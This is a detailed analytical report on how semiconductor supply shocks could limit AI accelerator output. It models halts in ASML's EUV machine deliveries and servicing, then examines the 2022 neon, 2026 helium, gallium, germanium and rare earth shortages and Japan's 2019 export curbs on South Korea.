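Newer machines also print faster. ASML told investors that its 2027 deliveries would add about 45% more wafer capacity than its 2026 deliveries, with only 30% more machines. Counting machines therefore understates the capacity lost in a year without deliveries. If 85 new machines each printed 230 wafers an hour and 340 older ones averaged 160, the new ones would make up 20% of the fleet but provide 26% of its capacity.

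### Three years without deliveries or servicing

A simple formula covers both kinds of shock:

fleet next year = fleet × (1 − loss rate) + deliveries

Here the fleet is the number of working machines, and a machine that runs half its normal hours counts as half. Halting deliveries sets the last term to zero, while halting servicing raises the loss rate.

The table starts with 340 machines at the end of 2026, which is the middle of Patel's range plus that year's 65 deliveries. It assumes that, without a shock, ASML would deliver 85 machines in 2027 and 110 a year in 2028 and 2029, and no machines would retire. The figures in brackets show how far each fleet falls below its no-shock size.

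| Case | Loss rate | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0% | 425 | 535 | 645 |
| No deliveries in 2027 only | 0% | 340 (−20%) | 450 (−16%) | 560 (−13%) |
| No deliveries for three years | 0% | 340 (−20%) | 340 (−36%) | 340 (−47%) |
| No servicing, normal deliveries | 25% | 340 (−20%) | 365 (−32%) | 384 (−40%) |
| Neither | 25% | 255 (−40%) | 191 (−64%) | 143 (−78%) |
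| Neither, parts run out quickly | 60% | 136 (−68%) | 54 (−90%) | 22 (−97%) |

The loss rates are guesses, because no chipmaker has run a fleet of EUV machines without ASML's help. Repair times give a rough idea of their size. A machine that is available 90% of the time runs for nine hours for each hour it is down. If repairs took four times as long, it would run nine hours in every 13, which would cut its working hours by 23%. That would be a one-time loss. The fleet would keep shrinking by 25% a year, as in the table, only if machines kept failing and fabs couldn't get the parts to fix them.

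A 60% rate might apply if fabs held few spares and had to strip parts from some machines to keep others running. Stripping wouldn't help much with parts that wear out at the same speed in every machine, such as collectors.

Losing a year of deliveries removes as many machines as a 25% loss rate does in its first year, because 85 is a quarter of 340. But the chips would be lost at different times. A new machine takes months to install, and chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the machine is delivered, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. If deliveries stopped in January 2027, chip buyers would notice very little until 2028. If servicing stopped, the first machines could stop working within weeks, and accelerator shipments would start to fall a few months later.

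They would also recover differently. After a break in deliveries, ASML would have to build the missing machines on top of its normal output, and it already plans to use nearly all its capacity. After a break in servicing, most of the idle machines would still be repairable. A fab that got its parts and engineers back might restart many of them within months, much faster than ASML could build new ones, so the lost machines in the table are not necessarily gone permanently.

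Servicing could stop while deliveries continued if one part ran short and ASML used its stock to finish new machines instead of repairing old ones. That would usually be worse for chip supply than making the repairs, because a spare droplet generator can restart an existing machine in days, while a new machine needs thousands of other parts and months of installation.

### Why AI might not feel it at first

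Accelerator designers used only about an eighth of advanced logic wafers in 2025. If deliveries of EUV machines stopped, they could try to outbid the makers of phone and PC chips for capacity on the machines already running. Kearl sees this as the only way for AI to get more EUV capacity without waiting for new machines.

Judging by Patel's own numbers, more of this reserve seems to be left than he thinks. He expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would take 70 machines, or about a quarter of the fleet. Other countries are building too, but some of the American capacity won't hold Rubin-class chips, so a quarter seems a reasonable guess for AI's share of EUV time. Patel thinks the reserve is almost gone because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix, and he may be right about 3 nm, where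 AI chips are replacing Apple's.

If accelerators use a quarter of the 340 machines (85) at the end of 2026 and their needs double every year, they would need 170 machines at the end of 2027 and 340 at the end of 2028.

| End of year | Machines AI needs | Left for everything else, normal deliveries | Left for everything else, no deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 85 | 255 | 255 |
| 2027 | 170 | 255 | 170 |
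| 2028 | 340 | 195 | 0 |

With no deliveries in the first year, AI could still double its use of EUV capacity, but all other EUV products together would lose a third of theirs. By the end of the second year, AI would need the whole fleet. It would hit the limit sooner than that, because those other products include the server processors and network chips that AI data centres also need. A forecaster who tested only a one-year halt in a timeline model could therefore find almost no effect on AI and badly underestimate the effect of a two-year halt.

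Offering TSMC more money might not move the capacity to AI chips quickly either. According to Patel, TSMC prefers to give wafers to server processor makers first because it expects steadier demand from them than from AI chip makers. Customers with long-term contracts would also have to agree to give up their wafers.

### Memory needs EUV too

Logic accounts for most of the EUV passes in Patel's estimate, but DRAM accounts for around 800,000 of the 2 million if a 5 nm wafer makes about 14 passes. Each DRAM wafer makes only about five passes, but a gigawatt needs nearly three times as many DRAM wafers as logic wafers.

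The number of EUV passes per DRAM wafer is also rising. Older DRAM generations used only DUV. On the July earnings call, ASML's managers said that the 1b and 1c generations now ramping up use more EUV layers, and that memory makers increasingly replace several DUV exposures with a single EUV exposure. Memory makers bought 46% of ASML's machines by value in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and ASML expected its sales to them to grow by about 75% over the year.

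Because HBM is already scarce, a halt in EUV machine deliveries could limit accelerator production through a shortage of memory before a shortage of logic chips. SK hynix's Yongin fab and Samsung's fifth fab at Pyeongtaek would have finished buildings but too few machines. Moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM would help only as far as the two firms' stacking equipment allowed.

DRAM makers have a better fallback than logic makers, though. Micron made all its DRAM with DUV until its most recent generation, and Semiconductor Engineering notes that DUV still prints the core memory layers. If EUV machines became scarce, a memory maker could keep making an older generation for longer and accept fewer bits per wafer. TSMC has no version of its 3 nm process that works without EUV.

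### Fires and a planning mistake

On 3 January 2022, a fire broke out at ASML's plant in Berlin, which makes wafer tables, clamps and other parts. It damaged part of the area that made wafer clamps for EUV machines. ASML restarted production of DUV parts within days, and by mid-January it expected no significant effect on its output for the year. It had planned to ship about 55 EUV machines in 2022 and shipped 54.

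A fire in December 2018 at Prodrive, a Dutch electronics supplier, did more short-term harm. ASML estimated that the fire would delay about €300 million of sales from the first quarter of 2019, but expected to make them up later in the year.

Neither fire stopped ASML for long. Parts already in stock or inside half-built machines gave it time, and the Berlin fire affected only a small part of the site. A fire that destroyed Zeiss's equipment for coating or measuring EUV mirrors could be much worse. Patel calls this production "quite artisanal" and puts output at around a thousand mirrors a year. If such a fire halted deliveries for six months in 2027, the fleet at the end of the year would be about 43 machines, or 10%, smaller than expected.

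The more recent problem at Zeiss came from a bad forecast rather than an accident. In 2025, ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, than customers ended up wanting. In the StatementDog transcript, Dassen says ASML therefore started 2026 "rather weak" in these machines and would make up for it in the second half. ASML still expected to ship about 130 over the year, roughly as many as in 2025.

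That case gives some idea of how long ASML's suppliers need to respond, at least for DUV optics. They could raise output within about half a year when their factories were intact and ASML needed more than it had planned. Replacing a destroyed factory would take much longer.

### Export rules and servicing

A government could also stop ASML from servicing machines. This has happened only in China, and it affected only DUV machines because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine there.

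The controls have tightened in steps. In October 2022, new American rules barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. From September 2023, the Dutch government required licences to export the better immersion DUV machines. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Press reports in August 2024 suggested that the government would also let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China expire.

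These rules haven't ended the trade. In late 2025, ASML could still sell China machines including a version of the NXT:1980i, according to heise's *Lithography systems* (2025), and China accounted for 23% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2026. The main American proposal for going further is the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It reportedly covers servicing at certain Chinese fabs as well as sales. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware described the bill's consequences as impossible to predict.

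Chinese fabs that lost support have had mixed results. Fujian Jinhua, a new DRAM maker, lost its American suppliers in late 2018 when Washington restricted sales to it. The suppliers' engineers left, and the fab stopped work within months without reaching volume production. The flash memory maker YMTC lost American engineers in October 2022 and had to delay its expansion, but it kept its existing lines running and gradually brought in more Chinese equipment. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has continued to make 7 nm chips with DUV machines. Chinese fabs have reportedly also bought second-hand parts and hired outside engineers to upgrade old ASML machines.

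These cases suggest that a factory still learning to use its tools needs outside help far more than one that has run them for years. Losing EUV servicing would probably be worse than these cases suggest, because DUV machines are simpler, thousands are in use, and Chinese fabs kept some legal access to parts. EUV parts have hardly any second-hand market, and only ASML and its partners can make a collector.

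The governments that control ASML's exports have little reason to cut off Taiwan or South Korea. A loss of servicing there would more likely come from closed airspace or a blockade that kept out parts and visiting engineers. The catastrophic fab scenario might already include such a loss in Taiwan, in which case counting it again as a separate lithography shock would exaggerate the risk. In South Korea it would be a partial shock, and even plants that escaped damage in a war could slowly lose the use of their EUV machines.

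### Getting more wafers from the same machines

Upgrades are the quickest substitute for new machines. ASML sells packages that make existing EUV and DUV machines print faster, and Tom's Hardware notes that these can add capacity considerably sooner than a new machine or fab. To replace 85 missing machines, chipmakers would need 25% more wafers from each of the other 340. ASML has achieved a larger increase between models, from 160 to 230 wafers an hour, but upgrades can't bring every old machine up to the speed of a new one.

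Chipmakers are already using up this reserve. ASML expected its service and upgrade sales to grow by more than 30% in 2026, partly because customers wanted faster machines. The upgrades come from ASML, so they would help if a shortage of mirrors delayed new machines but not if ASML could ship nothing. A halt in deliveries would also keep chipmakers from getting the next model, the NXE:3800F, which will print 260 wafers an hour from early 2027.

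A fab could also speed up its machines without ASML by using a photoresist that needs less light. However, more sensitive resists tend to give rougher lines or poorer detail, which may cause more dies to fail. If the machines ran 10% faster but the share of working dies fell by 10%, the fab would make 1% fewer good chips (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

### Printing fine patterns with DUV

Multi-patterning lets a fab print fine lines without EUV. It splits one dense pattern across several masks and prints them in turn, with extra etching and deposition between exposures. TSMC used this method for its first 7 nm process, and SMIC still uses it.

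The number of DUV machines might not be the main obstacle. Suppose replacing each EUV pass took four passes through an immersion DUV machine that printed 200 wafers an hour and was available 90% of the time. A gigawatt of Rubin would then need 8 million immersion passes, or about five machines running for a year. The 130 immersion machines that ASML expected to ship in 2026 could in theory cover about 26 gigawatts a year.

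But fabs have already bought those machines for other layers. Each added exposure can be slightly misaligned with the last, and the extra steps need more etching tools, floor space and weeks in the fab. They would also use more neon, which DUV lasers need. TSMC would have to redesign its 3 nm process around DUV, which would probably take years and lower yields. If a fire at Zeiss or an export ban caused the original shortage, it might affect DUV machines too. The one other supplier of immersion machines, Nikon in Japan, is much smaller.

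EUV has no such alternative. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to produce many, and American or Taiwanese chipmakers could hardly count on buying them.

### Going back to 7 nm chips

Designers could instead make accelerators on older processes that need little or no EUV. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, used TSMC's 7 nm process and could do 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that a Blackwell chip does only about three times as many in the same format, and that much of this gain comes from better design. He asked whether Nvidia could put a modern design on 7 nm and get another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

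Dylan Patel agrees that companies might do this if they were desperate enough for computing power, but he thinks that comparing raw speed makes it look too easy. Large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Older processes fit less onto each chip, so more data has to move between chips and racks.

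As evidence, Patel says that Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as Nvidia's older Hopper chips when serving some large models at high speed. But both use the same family of TSMC processes, so the gap came from design and networking, not from smaller transistors. That weakens his case against 7 nm, since some of those changes might also work there. He says other changes couldn't be carried back to 7 nm, but he doesn't estimate how much speed a modern 7 nm chip would lose.

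Switching to older logic would also not solve the memory problem. A 7 nm accelerator still needs HBM, and if it had half the computing power of a Rubin chip and the same amount of memory, the same total computing power would require twice as much HBM. Each chip would also need its own space on a CoWoS wafer. The switch makes most sense if EUV machines fail in logic fabs while memory and packaging have spare capacity. In late 2026, with HBM sold out and packaging still tight, it would have added few accelerators.

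## Specialty gases and minerals: the 2022 neon scare and later cases

DUV lithography machines print most layers of an advanced chip, and their lasers need neon. In 2022, the war in Ukraine shut down two companies that supplied about half of the chip industry's neon. The import price in South Korea rose 24-fold, but no large chipmaker appears to have reported losing output. In 2026, another war cut off about a third of the world's helium, and so far no large chipmaker appears to have reported losing output from that either. A forecaster has to decide whether chipmakers can usually get through such shortages or were lucky both times.

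### Why a cheap gas can stop a fab

DeCarlo and Goodman (2022), in *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, valued the American market for excimer gas, the mixture inside DUV lasers, at about $40 million, roughly 15% of the price of one EUV machine. But the lasers produce no light without the gas, and a wafer that misses one exposure can't continue to the next step.

The lasers need neon that is 99.999% pure, and few companies can make it, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry. DeCarlo and Goodman say that requalifying gas from a new source can take 3 to 18 months. Photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which Japan put under tighter export controls in 2019, have similar problems.

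A substitute can fail because too little of it is made. Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and a physicist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said that neon could also do this but might cost 10,000 times as much. Ukraine's 2021 export price for rare gases ($228 per cubic metre) and the 2025 base price of helium ($12) suggest it may cost closer to 20 times as much. But neon couldn't replace helium at any price, because the world makes only about 0.8 million cubic metres of neon a year and chipmakers use roughly 40 million cubic metres of helium.

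High prices also do little to raise supply quickly, because most of these materials are by-products, and producers are unlikely to expand their main business just to get more of them. Neon comes from the large air-separation plants that supply oxygen to steelworks, helium from natural gas, gallium mostly from aluminium ore and germanium largely from zinc ore.

### How long a stock lasts

A simple rule gives the time before a shortage affects production:

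days of full production = buffer stock ÷ (daily use − remaining supply)

Daily use here means the fresh gas a fab needs each day after recycling. Suppose a fab that doesn't recycle uses 1,000 cubic metres of helium a day and has 30,000 in storage. If it loses 88% of its deliveries, it still gets 120 a day and draws the other 880 from storage, so the stock lasts 30,000 ÷ 880, or about 34 days. The 88% is Taiwan's dependence on Qatar for rare gases in 2025, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

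If the fab recycles 80% of its helium, it needs only 200 cubic metres of fresh helium a day. After the same percentage loss, it receives 24 cubic metres a day and draws the other 176 from its stock, which lasts 30,000 ÷ 176, or about 170 days.

| Helium recycled | Loses 30% of deliveries | Loses 88% of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 34 days |
| 50% | 200 days | 68 days |
| 80% | 500 days | 170 days |

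The 80% case is plausible, because Hutcheson (2026) reports in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses.

After the stock runs out, the fab could still run at 12% of its normal rate in the worst case. It could also slow down earlier to make the stock last. If the remaining supply covers daily use, the stock never runs out.

Helium is hard to store for long near a fab. It travels as a liquid at −269°C, and a transport tank can hold it for only about 45 days before it boils off, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. The largest reserves are in underground salt caverns in the United States, Germany and Russia, far from the fabs of Taiwan and South Korea.

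### Neon in 2022

In a DUV laser, an electric discharge makes argon or krypton combine briefly with fluorine. The resulting molecules give off ultraviolet light as they break apart, at 193 nm with argon and 248 nm with krypton. Neon makes up most of the gas and helps transfer energy to the other gases. Impurities build up in the mixture, so the fab has to keep replacing some of it, even though the laser doesn't use up the neon.

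EUV machines don't use these lasers, and TrendForce expected a neon shortage to affect chips made on older processes, which use DUV throughout. But a fab with no neon couldn't finish a 3 nm wafer either, because DUV machines print the wafer's coarser layers.

Before the war, Ingas, in Mariupol, produced 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres of neon a month and sold about three-quarters of it to the chip industry. Cryoin, in Odesa, produced 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres a month. Cyprus Mail's *Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips* (2022) reports Reuters' calculation that the two companies supplied 45% to 54% of the neon pure enough for chipmaking. Reuters used the research firm Techcet's estimate that chipmakers consumed about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021. Calculating directly from the companies' volumes gives a slightly wider range, about 43% to 60%.

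Other estimates were much higher. Evertiq's *Ukrainian-Russian conflict affects semiconductor gas supply* cites TrendForce's estimate that Ukraine had nearly 70% of world neon capacity, and KPMG's *Russia-Ukraine war* (2022) cites a press report that put the figure at 70% to 80%. These estimates may be out of date. DeCarlo and Goodman say Ukraine supplied about 70% of chipmakers' neon in 2014 but had since lost about 20% of the world market, as China added capacity and some chipmakers found other sources.

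World production also suggests a figure nearer half. *Helium and Rare Gases*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Goodin, 2026), puts world production at 800,000 cubic metres in 2024. At their pre-war rates, Ingas and Cryoin would have produced 38% to 53% of that. This is only a rough check, because the world total may have changed since the war began.

Countries varied widely in how much they relied on Ukrainian neon. American chipmakers got nearly all their imported chip-grade neon from Ukraine. In 2021, South Korea got 60% of its neon from China, 23% from Ukraine and 5% from Russia, according to Abachy.

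Neon prices had started rising before the invasion. In China, they rose from 400 yuan per cubic metre in October 2021 to more than 1,600 in late February 2022. South Korea's average import price rose from $122,000 a tonne in January to $2.9 million in June.

Chipmakers could afford even the June price. At that price, 540 tonnes would cost about $1.6 billion, or 0.3% of that year's chip sales of roughly $570 billion, compared with $66 million at the January price.

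Getting enough neon was a bigger worry than paying for it. Techcet's president thought the largest chipmakers might have enough neon in stock for two months or more, while many smaller ones had much less. With two months of stock, a fab that lost all its supply in late February would run out in late April. One that lost half would have enough until late June, and a Korean fab that lost 28% would have enough until about late September.

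South Korea had a domestic replacement by then. The steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC had been working on domestic neon since late 2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology*. By October 2022, SK hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from Korean producers, according to Daum's *SK hynix won't be importing neon gas from 2024*. That was more than the share South Korea had bought from Ukraine and Russia combined. Chinese suppliers also kept selling, though their average price in South Korea rose from $350,000 a tonne in the first quarter to $2.28 million in the second.

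It is less clear how American fabs managed. By the rule, a fab with two months of stock and only Ukrainian neon should have stopped that spring. Some probably had larger stocks than Techcet assumed, bought neon from China or from other users, or changed the gas in their lasers less often. A chipmaker can do all of these faster than a supplier can open a new neon plant, which one supply-chain executive told Reuters would take nine months to two years.

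The neon shortage ended in a glut. *Semiconductor cold wave and the impact of localization in South Korea*, a gas seller's summary of Korean customs data, gives an import price of $53,700 a tonne for one month of 2023, about 98% below the peak. Imports that month fell to 2.4 tonnes, the lowest in eight years. The Elec attributes the price drop partly to new Chinese and Korean suppliers and partly to Samsung and SK hynix cutting fab utilization as chip demand fell.

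### Helium in 2026

QatarEnergy stopped producing liquefied natural gas on 2 March 2026 after attacks on its plants, according to Caixin's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain* (2026). Its helium output stopped too, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments. Qatar produced 33% of the world's helium in 2025 (63 million of 190 million cubic metres), according to Goodin's figures.

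Early in the Qatar helium shutdown, the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that after about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and requalify suppliers, which could take months (EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*). Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* said chip manufacturing could face meaningful constraints if the disruption lasted through the summer.

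The helium shortage lasted through the summer. By October, spot prices had tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Other governments had added to the shortage by restricting exports. Russia introduced temporary controls in April (Global News, *Helium designated a critical material in the U.S. amid global supply risk*, 2026), and China imposed a temporary ban on 10 July (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, 2026).

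Even so, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, reported in late June that Infineon and STMicroelectronics had lost no production and that TSMC expected no significant impact. GlobalFoundries expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point per quarter.

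There is less evidence for the following months. Polar Semiconductor, which makes chips in Minnesota, had three helium suppliers, and one of them began rationing its deliveries to the company. In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any plants shutting down, but she works at a university and might not know about a small cut in output.

Chipmakers could outbid most other buyers for helium. They use about a fifth to a quarter of the world's helium, or 38 to 48 million cubic metres a year, and countries other than Qatar still produced about 127 million, enough for every fab if other users went without. One of those other users, a laboratory at the University of Chicago, had its supply cut to half of what it had used the year before.

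Storage also helped. Petroni and Orru cite an analyst at Moody's who says the caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Linde's new cavern in Texas can hold more than 80 million cubic metres, which is over a year of Qatar's production. American helium exports rose 70% after the war began. Based on 2025 volumes, that is about 27 million extra cubic metres a year, or a little over two-fifths of Qatar's previous output. By July, the United States was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

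Most of the lost supply could return quickly. In Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), Kornbluth says the shortage would probably end if the strait reopened. But Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* reports that repairing damaged equipment responsible for about 14% of Qatar's helium could take three to five years. Until then, the world would lack about 5% of its former supply.

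### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's mineral controls are a weaker test of accelerator supply, because accelerators use silicon chips and need little or none of most of these minerals. Gallium goes mainly into gallium arsenide and gallium nitride chips, which data centres use in lasers for optical links and in power supplies. Germanium goes into optical fibre, and advanced logic fabs also use small amounts of germane gas to grow silicon-germanium in transistors. A shortage could therefore delay a data centre without stopping accelerator production.

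China produces 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026). It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The licensing rules still apply.

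The suspension hardly helped American buyers at first. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole, 2026) found that Chinese exports of unwrought gallium fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered in early 2026. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025.

American gallium consumption still rose slightly, from 18,700 kg in 2024 to an estimated 19,000 kg in 2025. Companies held only 3,400 kg, enough for about 65 days if imports had stopped. But imports more than doubled to 25,000 kg, mostly from countries that recycle gallium from manufacturing scrap. Much of that scrap originally came from China, so recycling can't replace Chinese production indefinitely.

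Germanium followed a similar course. Tolcin (2026) reports in *Germanium* that China exported 7,520 kg of the metal in the first nine months of 2025, 79% less than in the same months of 2023. The European price reached $5,380 a kilogram in October 2025, nearly four times the 2023 average.

A USGS estimate cited in *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US* suggested that a ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in semiconductors. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, conclude that the controls raised prices by more than 200% without reducing American industrial consumption. Individual companies may still have lost money. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers, said it had received no permits to export them from China to the United States.

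Fabs use rare earths in polishing slurries, coatings that protect etching chambers, and magnets for precision motors. China put export controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and widened them in October, then suspended the wider rules after a trade truce (Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

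American imports of rare earth compounds rose from 8,120 tonnes in 2024 to an estimated 21,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the USGS (2026). But common elements such as cerium and lanthanum can dominate these totals and hide a shortage of a scarcer element. Carmakers lost output during this period. Ford, for example, closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked rare earth magnets. No comparable stoppage at a chip fab seems to have become public.

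| Case | Supply removed | Price peak | Duration | Reported loss of chip output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | 24 times the January price, in South Korea | Price back below January 2022 level in 2023 | None known |
| Helium, 2026 | About a third of world supply | About triple | Eight months by early November, continuing | None known |
| Gallium | 94% of Chinese exports in 2025 | $1,850/kg, more than triple | Controls since August 2023 | None known for accelerators |
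| Germanium | 79% of Chinese metal exports, 2023 to 2025 | $5,380/kg, nearly four times the 2023 average | Controls since August 2023 | None known for accelerators |
| Rare earths | Unclear | Varied by element | Controls since April 2025 | None known |

### Resilience, large stocks or weak demand

Weak chip demand explains the end of the neon shortage better than it explains how fabs kept running at the start. Chips were still scarce when the war started, and the neon price peaked in June 2022, before memory makers cut production. In 2026, memory and packaging were both in short supply, so there was no drop in chip demand to reduce the need for helium.

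In both cases, stocks helped mainly by giving chipmakers time to find other supplies. Being able to outbid other users was probably just as important for helium, but it would help less with neon. Chipmakers use about 540 tonnes of neon a year, roughly three-quarters of the world's total. If half the world's supply disappeared and they bought everything that was left, they would still be a third short. To close that gap, they would need more production, larger stocks or less neon per wafer. The helium case is therefore a poor guide to materials that only chipmakers buy, since there are no other users to outbid.

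The survival rule shows one way the outcome could be worse now that memory and packaging plants are so busy. If a fab holds 60 days of stock at its normal rate of use and loses 30% of its deliveries, the stock lasts 200 days at normal production. It would last 600 days if weak demand had reduced production to 80% of normal, but only 150 if the fab were running 10% above normal.

Lost output is also harder to recover when plants are running at full capacity. In 2023, a memory maker that lost a month of production could have made it up on idle machines, but in late 2026 it would have no idle machines to use.

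A memory maker short of gas could prioritize HBM. If HBM used a fifth of its wafers and the shortage reduced total production by 10%, the firm could protect HBM by making 12.5% less ordinary DRAM. TSMC could likewise prioritize logic wafers for accelerators. It has much less other work to cut on its CoWoS lines, so a shortage that slowed them would reduce accelerator output almost immediately.

Near-full use therefore makes a long shortage more dangerous, but it doesn't make a short one much more likely to stop accelerator production. A reasonable model would assume no lost production for the first few months, then a loss that depends on how much of the missing supply chipmakers have replaced. A gas shortage can also affect Taiwan and South Korea at the same time.

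The record is too short to show that such losses are rare. Even if each of the five cases had a 45% chance of causing a reported loss, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them did (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). That calculation treats the cases as independent and equally severe, which they weren't. Small losses could also be missing from the record, because a large chipmaker might never mention losing 1% of one fab's wafers.

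## Japan's 2019 export curbs on Korea

Wars caused the neon and helium shortages, but governments can also restrict chip materials on purpose. In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three materials to South Korea, whose two memory makers, Samsung and SK hynix, had about three-quarters of the world DRAM market. A year later, Asia Business Daily reported no major damage but concluded that both countries had lost (*No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*, 2020).

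The episode is weak evidence that chipmakers can survive export curbs, because Japan required licences but never banned the sales, and the restrictions came during a slump in the memory market.

### Hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide

Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to etch away layers and clean wafers. China makes most of the crude chemical, but Japanese firms lead in removing the traces of arsenic or phosphorus that can ruin a chip. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) cites press reports that Japan makes 70% of the hydrogen fluoride used for etching.

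Suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, adjust each formula to one customer's process, so switching to another product takes months of testing. Photoresist also spoils after three to six months, which limits how much a fab can store. Fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic, is used mostly in flexible screens and printed circuits, so it matters least for memory.

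Japan's share of Korean imports depends on which customs codes one counts. *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) uses detailed Korean codes, while *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) uses broader international ones.

| Material | Japan's share of world output, press reports | Share of Korean imports, Kim | Share of Korean imports, Makioka and Zhang | Korean imports from Japan per month |
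|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 70% of etching grade | 43% | 32% | $5.3 million |
| Photoresist | About 90% | 94% | 88% | $26.1 million |
| Fluorinated polyimide | About 90% | 45% | 21% | $4.4 million |

The polyimide figures are the least reliable. A Korean trade association put Japan's share of Korea's imports at 94%, and Goodman and colleagues couldn't verify the world figure.

Korea spent about $36 million a month on the three materials combined. Its exports of chips and display parts were worth $8.4 billion a month, more than 200 times as much. Goodman and colleagues treat that $8.4 billion as the upper limit on what a complete stoppage could cost.

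### A licence for each shipment

Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced the rule on 1 July 2019. Until then, one bulk licence had covered many shipments. From 4 July, exporters had to apply for a licence for each shipment, with details of the buyer and the product. They also had to apply to the ministry's central licensing division instead of a local office, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019).

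CISTEC (2019), a Japanese centre for information on security-related trade, pointed out that the rule covered only grades already on international control lists. For photoresist, that meant mainly the kind used with EUV machines. Makioka and Zhang say it made up less than 1% of its customs category by quantity. But it cost at least $3,500 a kilogram, while Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged about $150, so it could have made up as much as a quarter of the category's value.

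METI justified the change by saying that export controls depend on trust between countries. BSS/AFP's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019) linked the change to a dispute over Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War.

Japan's licensing rule left sales to Korea legal but let officials decide whether and when each one went ahead. CISTEC's *On the Update to the Application of Export Controls* (2019) listed "It's an embargo" among the misconceptions about the rule, which was legally correct because an embargo prohibits sales. But a fab can't use a shipment that is still waiting for approval, and industry sources thought licences might take three months or more.

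| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2019 | Individual licences become compulsory for the three materials |
| 2 August | Japan's cabinet decides to remove South Korea from its list of 27 trusted trading partners |
| 8 August | METI announces the first licence under the new rule |
| 28 August | South Korea's removal from the list takes effect |
| September | Japan approves exports of fluorinated polyimide, and South Korea complains to the World Trade Organization |
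| Mid-November | Japan approves exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride |
| 20 December | METI allows three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales |
| March 2023 | The two countries' leaders agree to restore normal trade |
| By June 2023 | Japan has lifted the controls |

The August decision applied to far more than chips. Exporters lost the ordinary bulk licence for South Korea, although those that met stricter standards could apply for a special one. Haggard and Kim report in *Disrupting Supply Chains* that the controls could have covered about half of Korea's imports from Japan, but that Japan didn't use its wider powers.

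It is less clear how strictly Japan applied the rule to the three materials. Kim writes that Japan never enforced any restriction. Haggard and Kim say it "effectively blocked" liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months. Both could be right if officials left applications undecided instead of refusing them. The customs figures fit Haggard and Kim's account better, since Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride rounded to zero in August.

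### What Korea bought instead

Kim compares imports from Japan with their monthly average over the previous 18 months, which the table sets at 100.

| Material | July 2019 | Average, July to December 2019 | Average, July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 192 | 99 | 110 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 109 | 85 | 83 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17 | 8 | 12 |

These are dollar values, but quantities followed almost the same path, so prices hardly changed.

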